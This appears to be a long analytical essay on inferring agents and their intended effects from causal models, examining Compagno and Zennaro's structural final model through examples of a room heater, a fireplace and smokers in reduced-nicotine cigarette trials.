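response → goal ← conditions

Each response must also reach the goal under its own conditions and miss it under the others. One example is an anti-aircraft gun that turns as its target moves. Wallenmaier adds the example of sweating. Hot surroundings heat the body but also make it perspire, so its internal temperature stays normal.

In the house, the weather is the disturbance and the heater is the response. The heater is on in bad weather and off in good weather, and only these pairings make the room warm. Sommerhoff's definition fits the roof sensor as well as the person. It also fits the timer, with the season as the disturbance. It doesn't fit the survey, because there the weather doesn't affect the heater. So the sensor and the timer both count as purposive under Sommerhoff's definition, but Compagno and Zennaro have to exclude these two explanations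 before they can infer an agent.

Wallenmaier objects that directive correlation is all or nothing, whereas real bodies regulate imperfectly. The agent in the heater simulation leaves a quarter of days cold, so it would not meet the definition, although the collider test detects it easily. Wallenmaier also distinguishes active regulation from insulation, as in a thermos flask or the bark of a tree. A very well insulated house could stay warm in any weather with nobody touching the heater. A steady temperature is therefore not enough to suggest an agent, and the collider test is right to look for a dependence between the causes of the temperature.

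Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, adopted Sommerhoff's scheme as a general definition of regulation. Their examples include an airport control tower, a hunter shooting at a pheasant and a cow keeping its blood warm. They distinguish regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat when the temperature of the blood falls. But if somebody blows ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already sensed the cold. Regulation by error can't be perfect, since it needs some error to respond to.

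Sensing the cause improves regulation but doesn't require intentions, so this distinction doesn't separate people from thermostats. An ordinary thermostat waits for the room to cool, whereas a person can turn the heater on before a cold night. In a comment on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader similarly argues that a real thermostat senses the room and not the weather, so its diagram contains a loop. But the roof sensor also acts before the room cools, and many people turn the heater on only once they are shivering.

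Some philosophers call the thermostat goal-directed. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes a theory on which a system is goal-directed if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and compensates for disturbances on the way. The designer's intentions don't matter on this theory, so a system that came about by accident could be goal-directed, and a weapon could be directed at people its designer never meant to harm. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose ways to measure the two features and apply them to bacteria moving towards a chemical and to a person following a heat gradient. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and mention that a house with a thermostat could also be measured.

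The usual objection to such theories is that they include too much, such as a ball in a bowl, which returns to the bottom from wherever one pushes it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is clearly goal-directed, with a pendulum returning to rest, which is clearly not. According to *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel required the variables that control a goal-directed process to be independent over their normal range. A pendulum fails this condition because its displacement determines the force that pulls it back.

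The collider test has a similar safeguard. A correct graph of the pendulum already has an arrow from displacement to force, so their correlation doesn't contradict the graph. But for the same reason, the test no longer detects a thermostat once the model of the house includes it. The test detects regulation that the model leaves out, but it doesn't determine whether the regulator is a person, a device or an organ.

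In a house, it is easy to find out whether a device or a person is producing the correlation. The investigator can look for a thermostat, or leave the house empty for a month. The correlation will continue if a device was producing it and stop if a person was. Compagno and Zennaro require that researchers be able to test the agentless model independently of any agent, and emptying the house is the most direct way to do so. It is less clear how to do the same with a living cell or a computer network, where the investigator may not know which parts to remove.

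Before he changed his mind, Compagno rejected detecting actions, partly because he feared it would undermine causal research. If an invisible sprite could stop water from boiling at arbitrary moments, he wrote in *Final models*, nobody would know whether a prediction failed because of a wrong model or because of the sprite. A criterion that divided the world into caused events and free actions would create the same problem everywhere.

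The structural final model removes part of this worry, because its agent breaks no causal laws. In practice, though, the data still don't show whether to correct the graph or infer an agent. Compagno and Zennaro's claim to detect agents is therefore conditional. If the graph is right, the noise terms are independent, and the records are complete, then something outside the graph is setting the heater. That could be a thermostat, so even then the data don't establish that anybody acted.

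### An ordinary causal model with an intention in it

A follower of Davidson, for whom intentions are causes, might ask why anyone needs a structural final model, when one could add the intention to an ordinary causal model. Compagno worked out such a model in *Final models* in order to argue against it. It has separate variables for the temperature before the action (T₀) and after it (T₁), with the intention (I) in between:

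W → T₀ → I → H → T₁ ← W

The agent forms the intention only when T₀ is cold, so the model allows the same two kinds of day as Compagno's final model: bad weather with the heater on and good weather with it off. The graph has no loop because T₀ and T₁ are different variables.

Compagno objected that the intention is unnecessary in this model, since one can delete it and then T₀, leaving only an arrow from the weather to the heater, as with the roof sensor. This is true, but one can shorten any causal chain if one doesn't care about its intermediate steps. Here those steps matter because they explain why a person leaves the heater off when the oven is on, while a roof sensor turns the heater on anyway.

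Contrary to another of his objections, a causal model can express the thought that the agent would have left the heater off if she had liked the temperature. Setting T₀ to warm in bad weather removes the intention and leaves the heater off. If the thought is about her tastes rather than the temperature, one can add a variable for the temperature she likes. The model can also distinguish between the heater's effects. It has an arrow from the temperature to the intention, and it could leave out any arrow from, say, the heater's hum.

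By 2026 Compagno had conceded much of this. Compagno and Zennaro set out seven requirements, or "desiderata", for a model of intentions and use them to compare the structural final model with three earlier approaches.

One approach hides the agent in the noise. If the weather is bad on half of all days, the modeller makes the heater's noise term turn it on half the time. But the noise terms are independent, so the heater is on as often in good weather as in bad. Letting the two noise terms depend on each other would restore the correlation, but the model still wouldn't show what the agent is trying to achieve. Another approach adds an intention variable between the temperature and the heater without separating the times, which creates a loop. The remaining approach uses time steps, as in the Davidsonian model. Compagno and Zennaro score them as follows:

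| Requirement | Agent in the noise | Intention variable | Time steps | Structural final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal grounding: one agentless model, testable by itself, supports many different interventions | No | No | No | Yes |
| State-awareness: the model shows what the agent responds to | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-directedness: the model shows what the agent aims at | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
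| Explaining data: the model accounts for dependences that the agentless model cannot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discriminating intentions: the model helps separate intended effects from others | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acyclicity: the graph has no loops | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time-agnostic: the data need no time dimension | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

On this scoring, a model with time steps can do both tasks of teleological inference, which are explaining the correlation between weather and heater and telling intended effects from unintended ones. The case against the Davidsonian therefore rests on causal grounding and time.

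The failing mark for causal grounding seems too harsh. Compagno and Zennaro argue that a model with time steps has one policy built into the agent's variables, and so can't represent different agents acting on the same system. But their appendix defines a dynamic treatment as an operation that adds an agent's policy to a model without an agent, producing a new model. One can apply any number of policies to the same original model this way, as causal grounding requires.

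The objection about time is better, but it applies more to the data than to the model. A table with one row per day doesn't record T₀, but a model may contain unrecorded variables. The structural final model of the heater has three, and the Davidsonian model has only two, T₀ and the intention. If each day is a separate run, the Davidsonian model will fit the daily table just as well.

The structural final model is also lenient about what counts as goal-directed. Compagno and Zennaro require that the agent make some state as probable as possible, but their definition of an intentional intervention allows any rule, including one that turns the heater on only when the room would otherwise be cold or hot. If the weather and the heater are fair coins, this rule makes the room warm half the time, cold a quarter of the time and hot a quarter of the time. Other rules based on the same temperature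 could make it warm three quarters of the time, cold half the time or hot half the time. So although the formalism can represent a goal, an intervention can count as intentional without one.

The structural final model needs fewer variables than a Davidsonian account. Its agent responds to the temperature that the room would have had, which the equations of the house already determine. A Davidsonian who wants to describe somebody turning on the heater before a cold night has to add a variable for what the person expects, with its own equation, and can choose that equation to fit almost any behaviour. The structural final model allows less freedom because it assumes that the expectation is correct. But people misread thermometers and trust bad forecasts. A separate variable for the agent's expectation can represent such mistakes, whereas Compagno and Zennaro leave mistaken agents to future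 work.

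## The heater and the electricity bill: reading a goal from what never happens

Suppose an investigator has ruled out sensors, timers and selective records, and accepts that a person is setting the heater, but doesn't yet know what the person wants from it. Turning the heater on always both warms the room and raises the electricity bill. In *Final models*, Compagno argues that ordinary records can sometimes show which effect the person is after, because people who reliably get what they want keep certain situations from ever occurring.

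### Five goals in one room

Compagno's room has the same weather, heater and temperature as the later simulation, with T = W + H but no noise. It adds a fourth variable, the bill, which is B = H, cheap at 0 and expensive at 1. There are 24 conceivable combinations of these values, but the equations allow only four. For example, the heater can't be on while the room is cold. Compagno treats a goal as a further constraint of the same kind, which removes some of the four remaining states. In this table, "yes" marks the states that can occur if the person always achieves the goal:

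| Weather | Heater | Temperature | Bill | T = 1 | T < 2 | T > 0 | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (0) | Off (0) | Cold (0) | Cheap (0) | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Good (1) | Off (0) | Warm (1) | Cheap (0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Bad (0) | On (1) | Warm (1) | Expensive (1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Good (1) | On (1) | Hot (2) | Expensive (1) | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |

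(One of the paper's own tables pairs a cheap bill with the heater on and an expensive bill with the heater off, which contradicts the equation for B.)

Someone who wants the room warm but not hot runs the heater in bad weather and leaves it off in good weather. Someone who only wants to avoid a hot room never runs it in good weather, and someone who only wants to avoid a cold room always runs it in bad weather. Someone who cares only about a low electricity bill leaves the heater off whatever the weather.

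The weather affects the temperature but not the bill. Someone who sets the heater by the temperature therefore responds indirectly to the weather, while someone who sets it by the bill does not. If the heater depends on the weather, the person is after the temperature. The earlier paper can therefore use the records to distinguish the two branches of this fork without an experiment. The later paper, by Compagno and Zennaro, does not have this result, because it tests intentions only with experiments and leaves observational data to future work.

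The method works because the temperature has a second cause that varies by itself. Compagno gives a similar example in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, where a fire produces both heat and light. If a household lights fires on cold, bright mornings but not on warm, dark evenings, it presumably wants the heat. The bill in the four-variable room has no second cause. If the price of electricity changed from day to day, someone who cared about the bill would tend to use the heater on cheap days, and we could detect that pattern too.

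But the price and the weather would have to vary independently. If electricity were cheap in bad weather and expensive in good weather, a person watching the price would use the heater exactly like a person watching the thermometer. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno therefore accepts observational data as evidence of intentions only if the investigator controls for such common causes.

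The goals in the table also overlap, because every state possible under B = 0 is also possible under T < 2. If the heater stays off all year, the person may be saving money, or may dislike hot rooms and not mind cold ones. Compagno expects all three temperature goals to make the heater depend on the weather, but a person who only wants to avoid a hot room can do so by never using the heater. The dependence appears only if they sometimes turn it on in bad weather.

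Compagno notes in a footnote that someone might want both a warm room and a low bill. In good weather they can have both by leaving the heater off. In bad weather no state provides both, so they have to give one up, and we can't predict which from the table. Some other combinations of goals are impossible to detect. For example, a person who wants to save money and avoid a hot room allows the same states as a person who only wants to save money.

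### How a missing state counts as evidence

Suppose the room is never cold in ten days. We would expect this from somebody who wants it exactly warm. But somebody who only wants to avoid a hot room could also produce this record, since they are free to use the heater in bad weather. To compare the two goals, we need to know how often the second person would leave the room cold.

If the weather is bad half the time and this person uses the heater on half of the bad days, the room will be cold on a quarter of days. The probability of ten days without a cold one is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. Under the first goal, such a record is certain, so it favours that goal by about 18 to 1. Twenty days without a cold one would favour it by more than 300 to 1, but a single cold day would rule it out.

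The goal of avoiding a hot room doesn't imply that the room will be cold on a quarter of days. That figure depends on the person's habits. If they always used the heater in bad weather, no amount of data would distinguish them from someone who wanted the room exactly warm.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the weather during the ten days. A good day can't be cold under either goal, so it provides no evidence. Each bad day on which the heater is on halves the probability of the record under the looser goal. After five such days the probability is 1/32, but after ten good days it is still 1. The figure of 0.06 is an average over all possible weather, so an investigator who knows the actual weather should use the probability for that weather instead.

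In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm that infers what a person wants from how she left a room, and they found the same limit. In one simulation, Alice has crossed a room with a fragile vase in the middle. The vase is unbroken, and the algorithm infers that she cares about it, because somebody indifferent would often have walked through it. In another, the vase is nowhere near her route, so finding it intact is no evidence of what she wants. The algorithm gives the vase almost no weight, and a robot acting on the inferred preferences breaks it.

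Another simulation resembles the heater and the bill. Alice has used up a battery, and a toy train is still running. The algorithm infers both that she wants the train to run and that she wants fewer batteries, because either preference would explain what she did almost equally well. Nothing in the simulation changes one effect without the other, as the weather does in the heater example.

*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* states, in Bayesian terms, the general principle that an absence is more informative the less we expected it. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer criticises the stricter view that an absence counts as evidence only if we would very probably have found something had it been there. Geologists who study the distant past often reason from absences, even though they seldom have a high chance of finding evidence. Brewer thinks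 this is justified because it lets them investigate the auxiliary hypotheses on which their main hypothesis depends.

In the heated room, collecting more records can meet even the stricter standard. Any one day is unlikely to be cold, but under the looser goal the chance of at least one cold day over ten days is 94%. Brewer's suggestion is still useful, because a year without a cold day is also a reason to check whether the weather was ever bad and whether the thermometer works.

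Comparing the two goals raises what Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call the problem of granularity. They ask how to tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it in less than a certain number of minutes. In such cases, one goal adds a condition to the other. In the room, T = 1 adds the condition T > 0 to T < 2. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that separating such goals requires precise definitions, which are impractical outside toy examples. The room is a toy example, with three temperatures and a stipulated rate of cold days. In a real house, there would always be finer goals to consider, such as a warm room by seven o'clock.

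The other extreme is a goal that excludes nothing. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that anything can be described as an agent that values every outcome equally. This description never makes a false prediction, but it doesn't help predict what the supposed agent will do.

### Agents who sometimes fail

Compagno's table assumes the person always succeeds. Compagno and Zennaro make a similar assumption because it is the easiest way to interpret the data. But people forget. Suppose someone who wants the room exactly warm forgets the heater on one bad day in ten, which leaves the room cold on 5% of days. Ten days without a cold one would then favour this goal over the looser one by about 11 to 1, instead of 18 to 1. One cold day in the ten would no longer rule the goal out, and the record would still slightly favour it, by about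 1.7 to 1.

This calculation requires knowing how often the person fails. If we know nothing about that, their behaviour is compatible with any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour a planner, and show that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. A person who uses the heater only in bad weather may want a warm room and be good at getting it, or may hate warm rooms and make the worst possible choice every time.

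Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation is hardly any longer to write down than the first, though it sounds more complicated. One takes the description of the competent person, reverses the goal, and adds an instruction to do the opposite of what would achieve the reversed goal. A preference for simple explanations therefore doesn't rule it out. The person's beliefs cause a similar difficulty, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

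We can rule out these possibilities by assuming that the agent is competent and knows the causal graph. The assumption is reasonable for heaters, but we can't infer it from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and they infer from this that people must share such assumptions.

We can identify the *variable* that the person cares about with a narrower assumption, made in Compagno and Zennaro's formalism, that the agent responds only to the effect it intends. Somebody who responded only to the bill couldn't make the heater depend on the weather, whatever rule they followed. So if the heater does depend on the weather, the person is responding to the temperature, even if we can't tell whether they like warm rooms or hate them.

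Another approach is to model the failures. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes agents that plan a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. Its algorithm can infer their goals from plans that involve backtracking or that fail irreversibly. If somebody carries wet logs to the stove and the room stays cold, such a method might still infer that they want a warm room. But it needs a step-by-step record of their actions, which a daily table of weather, heater and temperature doesn't contain.

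### What the simulated agent responds to and what it achieves

The goals in Compagno's table specify a value, such as T = 1, whereas an intentional intervention specifies only the variable the agent responds to and a rule for responding. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents who care about the same variable, the number of bicycles in the world, but one wants as many as possible and the other as few as possible.

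The agent in Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, which has the heater on only if the room would otherwise be cold, seems to want to avoid a cold room, yet it leaves just as many days cold as there would be without it. Other rules and other heaters give different results. Ignoring the tiny noise in the temperature, the proportions of cold, warm and hot days are as follows:

| Heater without the agent | Agent's rule | Cold | Warm | Hot |
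|---|---|---|---|---|
| On half the time | No agent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| On half the time | On if the room would be cold, otherwise off | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| On half the time | On unless the room would be hot | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| On half the time | On if cold, off if hot, left alone if warm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always off | No agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always off | On if the room would be cold, otherwise off | 0 | 1 | 0 |

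The published rule creates cold days by switching off a heater that would otherwise have been on. If the heater would be on half the time without the agent, the rule creates as many cold days as it prevents. If the heater would be on nine days in ten, the rule raises the share of cold days from 5% to 45%.

An investigator who compared the simulated records with Compagno's table would find cold and warm days but no hot ones, and would conclude that the agent wants to avoid a hot room. This identifies the right variable and correctly describes what the agent achieves, but it doesn't match the rule's apparent purpose of heating a cold room.

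The simplest repair is to assume that the heater, like most heaters, stays off unless somebody turns it on. The same rule then keeps the room warm every day. The records contain only the two states that T = 1 allows, so the rule's apparent purpose matches its result.

If the heater might come on by itself, the agent needs a different rule. It could turn the heater on unless the room would otherwise be hot, which prevents cold days but makes a quarter of days hot. The records would look the same as those of a person who turns the heater on when the room would be cold and never touches it otherwise, because in both cases the heater is on every day the weather is bad and half the days it is good.

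To keep the room warm every day, the agent has to leave the heater alone when the room would be warm anyway. This requires a rule of the form f(T, H), because T alone doesn't determine whether the heater or the weather would be warming the room. Under the simulation's probabilities, each of these two cases occurs on a quarter of days. A rule based on T alone must fail in one of them, so it can keep the room warm on at most three quarters of days.

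## Why people smoke: finding the intended effect in a fork

The weather helps separate the heater's two effects because it changes the temperature without changing the bill. When nothing in ordinary life separates two effects in this way, an investigator may have to separate them by experiment. Compagno and Zennaro's example is the fork P ← S → D, in which smoking (S) gives a person pleasure (P) and damages their lungs (D).

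If every cigarette brings both pleasure and lung damage, a person who smokes for pleasure and a person who smokes to damage their lungs will leave the same records. Compagno therefore asks what a smoker would do if cigarettes brought only one of these effects. He expects most smokers to quit if cigarettes stopped giving pleasure, and to carry on if cigarettes stopped harming them. This is a hypothesis to test, and Compagno and Zennaro allow that an investigator might find somebody who smokes to damage their lungs, however irrational that seems.

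### Setting one effect at a time

Compagno and Zennaro call the general problem "intention discovery". The investigator knows the agentless model and that an agent sets some variable X by a rule f(y), and has to find out which of X's effects y stands for. The answer is a variable, such as pleasure, and doesn't include what the agent wants from that variable.

Their third proposition is that in a simple fork, an investigator can find the answer by intervening on the effects of X. The proof uses the structural final model. If a person smokes for pleasure, an arrow runs from P, the pleasure in the copy without the agent, to S*, the smoking in the copy with the agent. No arrow runs from D to S*. The experimenter fixes one effect at a chosen value in both copies and then lets the agent act:

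- **Fixing the damage.** This cuts damage off from smoking. Nothing leads from D to S*, so the person smokes just as often whatever value the experimenter chooses.
- **Fixing the pleasure.** This cuts pleasure off from smoking but leaves the arrow from P to S*. The agent now responds to the experimenter's value p, so S* = f(p). If f gives different results for two values of p, the person's smoking will differ between them.

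If changing an effect changes the action, the agent is responding to that effect. The proof extends to forks with more than two effects, as long as the experimenter can change each one separately, which is harder when one effect causes another.

This reverses the usual experiment, in which a researcher changes a cause and watches its effect. In the agentless model, fixing the pleasure cannot change how much somebody smokes, because arrows run only from causes to effects. So if smoking does change, something outside that model must be responding to the pleasure. The fork test can therefore detect agents too, but like the collider test, it would also detect a device that responded in the same way.

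The proof requires two values with different results, and the experimenter has to find them. An agent with a constant rule, who smokes regardless of the pleasure it gives, would never respond.

### The simulated smoker

In Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, P = 0.5S + noise + 1 and D = 0.3S + noise, where the two noise terms are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without the agent, S is a fair coin flip. The agent smokes if P is greater than 1.

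Under these equations, if S would have been 0, P is greater than 1 whenever its noise is positive, which has probability 0.5. If S would have been 1, the noise only has to be above −0.5, which has probability 0.69. The two cases are equally likely, so the agent smokes about 60% of the time.

Compagno and Zennaro then run the experiments do(D = 0) and do(P = 0). They find no change in smoking from the first and a large change from the second. The table gives the exact rates and adds three other experiments for comparison:

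| Experiment | How often the agent smokes |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Damage fixed at 0 | 60% |
| Pleasure fixed at 0 | Never |
| Pleasure fixed at 0.5 | Never |
| Pleasure fixed at 2 | Always |
| Cigarettes add nothing to pleasure | 50% |

An experimenter who compared only the values 0 and 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores pleasure, because both values are below the threshold of 1. Comparing either value with ordinary smoking would avoid the mistake here, because ordinary pleasure is sometimes above the threshold. But if a smoker's pleasure were always above 1, fixing it at 2 would change nothing, so this kind of comparison can also fail.

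Compagno and Zennaro describe do(P = 0) as removing the pleasurable effects of smoking, but it holds the agent's total pleasure at zero, including pleasure from every other source. If cigarettes only stopped adding to pleasure, P would be 1 plus noise, and the agent would still smoke half the time. Most of the fall from 60% to zero therefore comes from removing pleasures unrelated to cigarettes. The smaller fall, from 60% to 50%, is also much harder to detect. An experimenter would need around 400 observations under each condition for an 80% chance of finding it.

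In this simulation, ordinary records would also be enough to identify the intended effect. Smoking adds 0.5 to pleasure, but the agent's records show pleasure about 2.06 higher when the agent smokes, because the agent smokes mostly when pleasure would have been high anyway. Damage is 0.3 higher when the agent smokes, which is exactly what smoking adds. An investigator who knows the agentless equations can therefore see that the agent chooses when to smoke based on pleasure, not damage. As with the heater and the bill, this works because the effect has another source that varies.

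### Blocking an effect and supplying it

There are two ways to stop an action from making a difference to one of its effects. Blocking prevents the action from producing the effect, as when a cigarette gives no pleasure. Supplying provides the effect without the action, as when an oven has already warmed the room. These correspond to Anscombe's two ways of contradicting an intention. In both cases, someone who acts only to bring about the effect should stop acting.

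Neither of Compagno and Zennaro's simulated agents does this:

| Agent | Effect absent whatever the agent does | Effect present whatever the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Heater agent (on if T is below 0.5) | Heater always on | Heater always off |
| Smoker (smokes if P is above 1) | Never smokes | Always smokes |
| Somebody who acts only to make a difference | Doesn't act | Doesn't act |

The heater agent acts when the outcome would otherwise be missing, so it responds sensibly when something else supplies that outcome. But in a room that stays cold whatever it does, it leaves the useless heater on forever. The smoker acts when the pleasure would be there anyway, so it gives up when no pleasure is available but smokes constantly when another source provides plenty.

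Both rules have the form f(y), where y is the value the effect would have had without the agent. The smoker's rule would make more sense if y were the pleasure smoking would bring. Compagno and Zennaro seem to have this in mind when they write that people wouldn't smoke if they got no pleasure from it, but that isn't how they define y.

To respond correctly to both blocking and supplying, an agent has to compare the effect if they act with the effect if they don't. For example, suppose a person smokes only if a cigarette would raise their pleasure by at least 0.4. An ordinary cigarette raises it by 0.5, so they smoke. Blocking or supplying the pleasure reduces this increase to zero, so they stop. This rule uses two hypothetical values of pleasure, whereas an intentional intervention uses only one.

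The fork test can still identify the variable without this repair, because both simulated agents change their behaviour when the experimenter changes the right effect. But the direction of the change is hard to interpret. If supplying pleasure makes somebody smoke more, they may be following the simulated rule, or they may smoke for another reason and smoke more when in a good mood.

### Lighting a fire for heat or for light

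Supplying an effect doesn't always take an experiment, since the seasons supply heat. In Compagno's fireplace model, oxygen and wood cause fire, and fire causes heat and light. His hypothesis is that people light fires for the heat. If so, they should leave the fireplace unlit when the room is already warm, and it shouldn't matter how bright the room is:

| Room beforehand | Somebody who wants heat | Somebody who wants light |
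|---|---|---|
| Cold and dark | Lights the fire | Lights the fire |
| Cold and bright | Lights the fire | Doesn't |
| Warm and dark | Doesn't | Lights the fire |
| Warm and bright | Doesn't | Doesn't |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the intentions. A simple comparison of summer with winter mostly uses the other two rows, because summer evenings are bright as well as warm, so an unlit fireplace on a July evening fits both hypotheses. Compagno therefore adds a check on light, in which the investigator compares bright and dark rooms at the same temperature.

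The investigator also has to know how warm the room was before anybody lit the fire. If the records contain only one temperature for each evening, taken after the fires were lit, the rooms with fires will be warm, and people will seem to light fires in rooms that don't need them. In the structural final model, this means using the observed temperature in place of the temperature without the agent. The outdoor temperature is a reasonable substitute for the temperature without the agent, since the fire doesn't affect it.

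Seasons change other things too. A town might ban open fires during a dry summer, and then nobody would light one even for the heat. Cold summer nights without a ban would help to rule out such explanations. An investigator could also block the heat by using an electric fireplace that shows flames with its heating element off. Anyone who still turned it on in a cold, dark room would presumably want the light, or just like looking at the flames.

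### Cigarettes with very little nicotine

Nobody can fix a smoker's pleasure at a chosen value, but researchers can remove most of the nicotine, the main addictive drug in tobacco. Donny, Denlinger and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes*, did this with 840 American smokers who had no plans to quit. They randomly assigned each person to smoke either their usual brand or one of six experimental cigarettes for six weeks, free of charge. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which experimental cigarette anybody had. In the sixth week, the participants reported smoking the following amounts, including any cigarettes from outside the trial:

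| Nicotine per gram of tobacco | Cigarettes per day |
|---|---|
| Usual brand | 22.2 |
| 15.8 mg (typical of commercial brands) | 21.3 |
| 5.2 mg | 20.8 |
| 2.4 mg | 16.5 |
| 1.3 mg | 16.3 |
| 0.4 mg | 14.9 |

People given the weakest of these cigarettes smoked 30% less than people given the normal-strength experimental ones, so nicotine affects how much people smoke. Many later trials have also found that very-low-nicotine cigarettes reduce smoking, according to *Nicotine Intervention and Communication for Empowering Reduction (NICER)*.

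The trial also gives a real example of the threshold problem. Cutting nicotine by two thirds, from 15.8 to 5.2 mg, made no significant difference to how much people smoked. If Donny and colleagues had tested only those two strengths, they might have concluded that smokers don't care about nicotine.

Before the trial, the participants smoked about 15.6 cigarettes a day. During it, those given the weakest cigarettes smoked only slightly less than that, while those given normal ones smoked several more a day, probably because the cigarettes were free. The randomised comparison is still valid, but the difference of nearly a third between the groups doesn't mean that smokers cut their usual habit by that much.

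In Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, smoking stops when pleasure is fixed at zero. In the trial, people still smoked about 15 cigarettes a day, perhaps because six weeks is a short time, or because smoking offers more than nicotine, such as taste and ritual. The blocking was also incomplete, since more than 70% of the people given reduced-nicotine cigarettes admitted smoking at least one cigarette from outside the trial.

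Donny and colleagues also tested a version of the weakest cigarette with more tar, and it had a similar effect on the number of cigarettes people smoked. This result provides hardly any evidence about whether people smoke for the lung damage, the other branch of the fork, even though Compagno and Zennaro define that damage as tar deposits. The participants didn't know how much tar their cigarettes contained, and six weeks of extra tar would do no harm they could notice, so even somebody who smoked to ruin their lungs would have had no reason to change how much they smoked.

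Medical researchers keep participants from knowing their treatment so that expectations don't affect the results. To test intentions, however, the experimenter needs to change the agent's expectations. The nicotine test could work without telling smokers what had changed because they can feel the effects of nicotine, but they still need time to learn what the new cigarettes do. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* (Donny and White, 2022) describes laboratory studies in which smokers puff harder on their first few low-nicotine cigarettes and then stop trying to compensate. In one type of experiment, smokers have to work harder and harder for each puff. People who have just received low-nicotine cigarettes work about as hard as people with normal ones, but after repeated use they work less. A test that ended after the first cigarette could therefore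 miss the effect.

### Whether people smoke *for* the nicotine

A response to nicotine doesn't by itself show that nicotine is the purpose of smoking. Nicotine is addictive, so today's cigarettes could make a person smoke more tomorrow by strengthening a habit, even if the person isn't aiming at anything. Weak cigarettes would then reduce smoking by weakening the habit. The people with the weakest cigarettes did become less dependent on smoking during the trial, which is consistent with both habit and intention.

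*Negative mood reverses devaluation of goal-directed drug-seeking* describes an experiment that helps to separate goal-directed smoking from habit. Young adult smokers learned which responses earned tobacco, then chose between responses without receiving the rewards. They sought tobacco less when they had just smoked their fill than when they had abstained. They couldn't have learned during the test that tobacco had become less attractive, so they must have combined their knowledge of what the response earned with how much they currently wanted tobacco. A pure habit would have continued unchanged. But the difference disappeared when the experimenters put the participants in a bad mood, either because the mood made tobacco attractive again or because it interfered with their use of what they had learned.

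Letting people smoke their fill supplies the effect, but this test can fail if they are planning ahead. In another experiment of this kind, smokers kept responding at high rates to cues associated with tobacco after they had smoked enough. *The evaluation of devaluation* offers a simple explanation: they knew they would want cigarettes again later, so they kept collecting them. Heating a room doesn't raise this problem, because nobody can save today's warmth for next week.

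Researchers can also supply nicotine without a cigarette. In *Smoking reduction using electronic nicotine delivery systems*, Rose, Frisbee and colleagues (2023) gave 94 daily smokers e-cigarettes and skin patches, each containing either nicotine or a placebo. Among people with nicotine patches, smoking fell over eight weeks from 18.6 to 8.6 cigarettes a day for those with nicotine e-cigarettes, and from 18.7 to 11.2 for those with placebo e-cigarettes. Carbon monoxide in the breath, a more objective measure of smoking, fell by 43% in the nicotine e-cigarette group and 6% in the placebo e-cigarette group.

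Nicotine in the e-cigarettes therefore reduced smoking, but nicotine in the patches had no significant effect. Rose and colleagues point out that a patch delivers a steady dose, whereas a cigarette delivers a sharp peak. If smokers want the peak, "nicotine" is too broad a name for the effect they intend, and a steady supply won't give them that effect. The patch result is weak evidence, though, since only 17 people with placebo patches provided breath measurements at the end. The researchers also told participants that the goal was to switch to e-cigarettes, which may be why people with placebo e-cigarettes reported smoking so much less.

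*If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data* questions whether smokers want nicotine on its own. It cites an experiment in which smokers chose between a nicotine nasal spray and a placebo spray. Those who had abstained from smoking chose each equally often, and those who hadn't chose the placebo 70% of the time. But a nasal spray is an unfamiliar and rather unpleasant way to take nicotine, so smokers might reject it even if they wanted the effects of inhaled nicotine.

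Higgins, Sigmon and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Nicotine Cigarettes and E-Cigarettes in High-Risk Populations*, combined blocking with supplying. Their 326 participants had affective disorders, were in treatment for opioid addiction, or were women with little formal education. After 16 weeks, people given normal cigarettes smoked 22.5 a day, and people given very-low-nicotine cigarettes smoked 14.3. People given tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes as well as the low-nicotine cigarettes smoked 11.8 cigarettes a day, which was not a significant further reduction. But those whose e-cigarettes came in flavours of their choice, such as mango, smoked 7.6.

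Both kinds of e-cigarette contained the same concentration of nicotine, so the flavours must have made the difference, either because people enjoyed them or because they led people to inhale more nicotine. Urine tests showed no significant difference between the four groups in cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, so even the people with only low-nicotine cigarettes may have been getting a good deal of nicotine elsewhere. Together, the trials are strong evidence that people smoke partly for nicotine, but they don't support the view that nicotine is all smokers want.

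### Effects that people put up with

People also respond to effects they dislike. Suppose a smoker values the pleasure of a cigarette at 5 and the damage it does at −3, so they smoke. If an experimenter doubles the damage, to −6, it outweighs the pleasure and they stop. Their smoking depends on the damage, even though they don't smoke in order to cause it.

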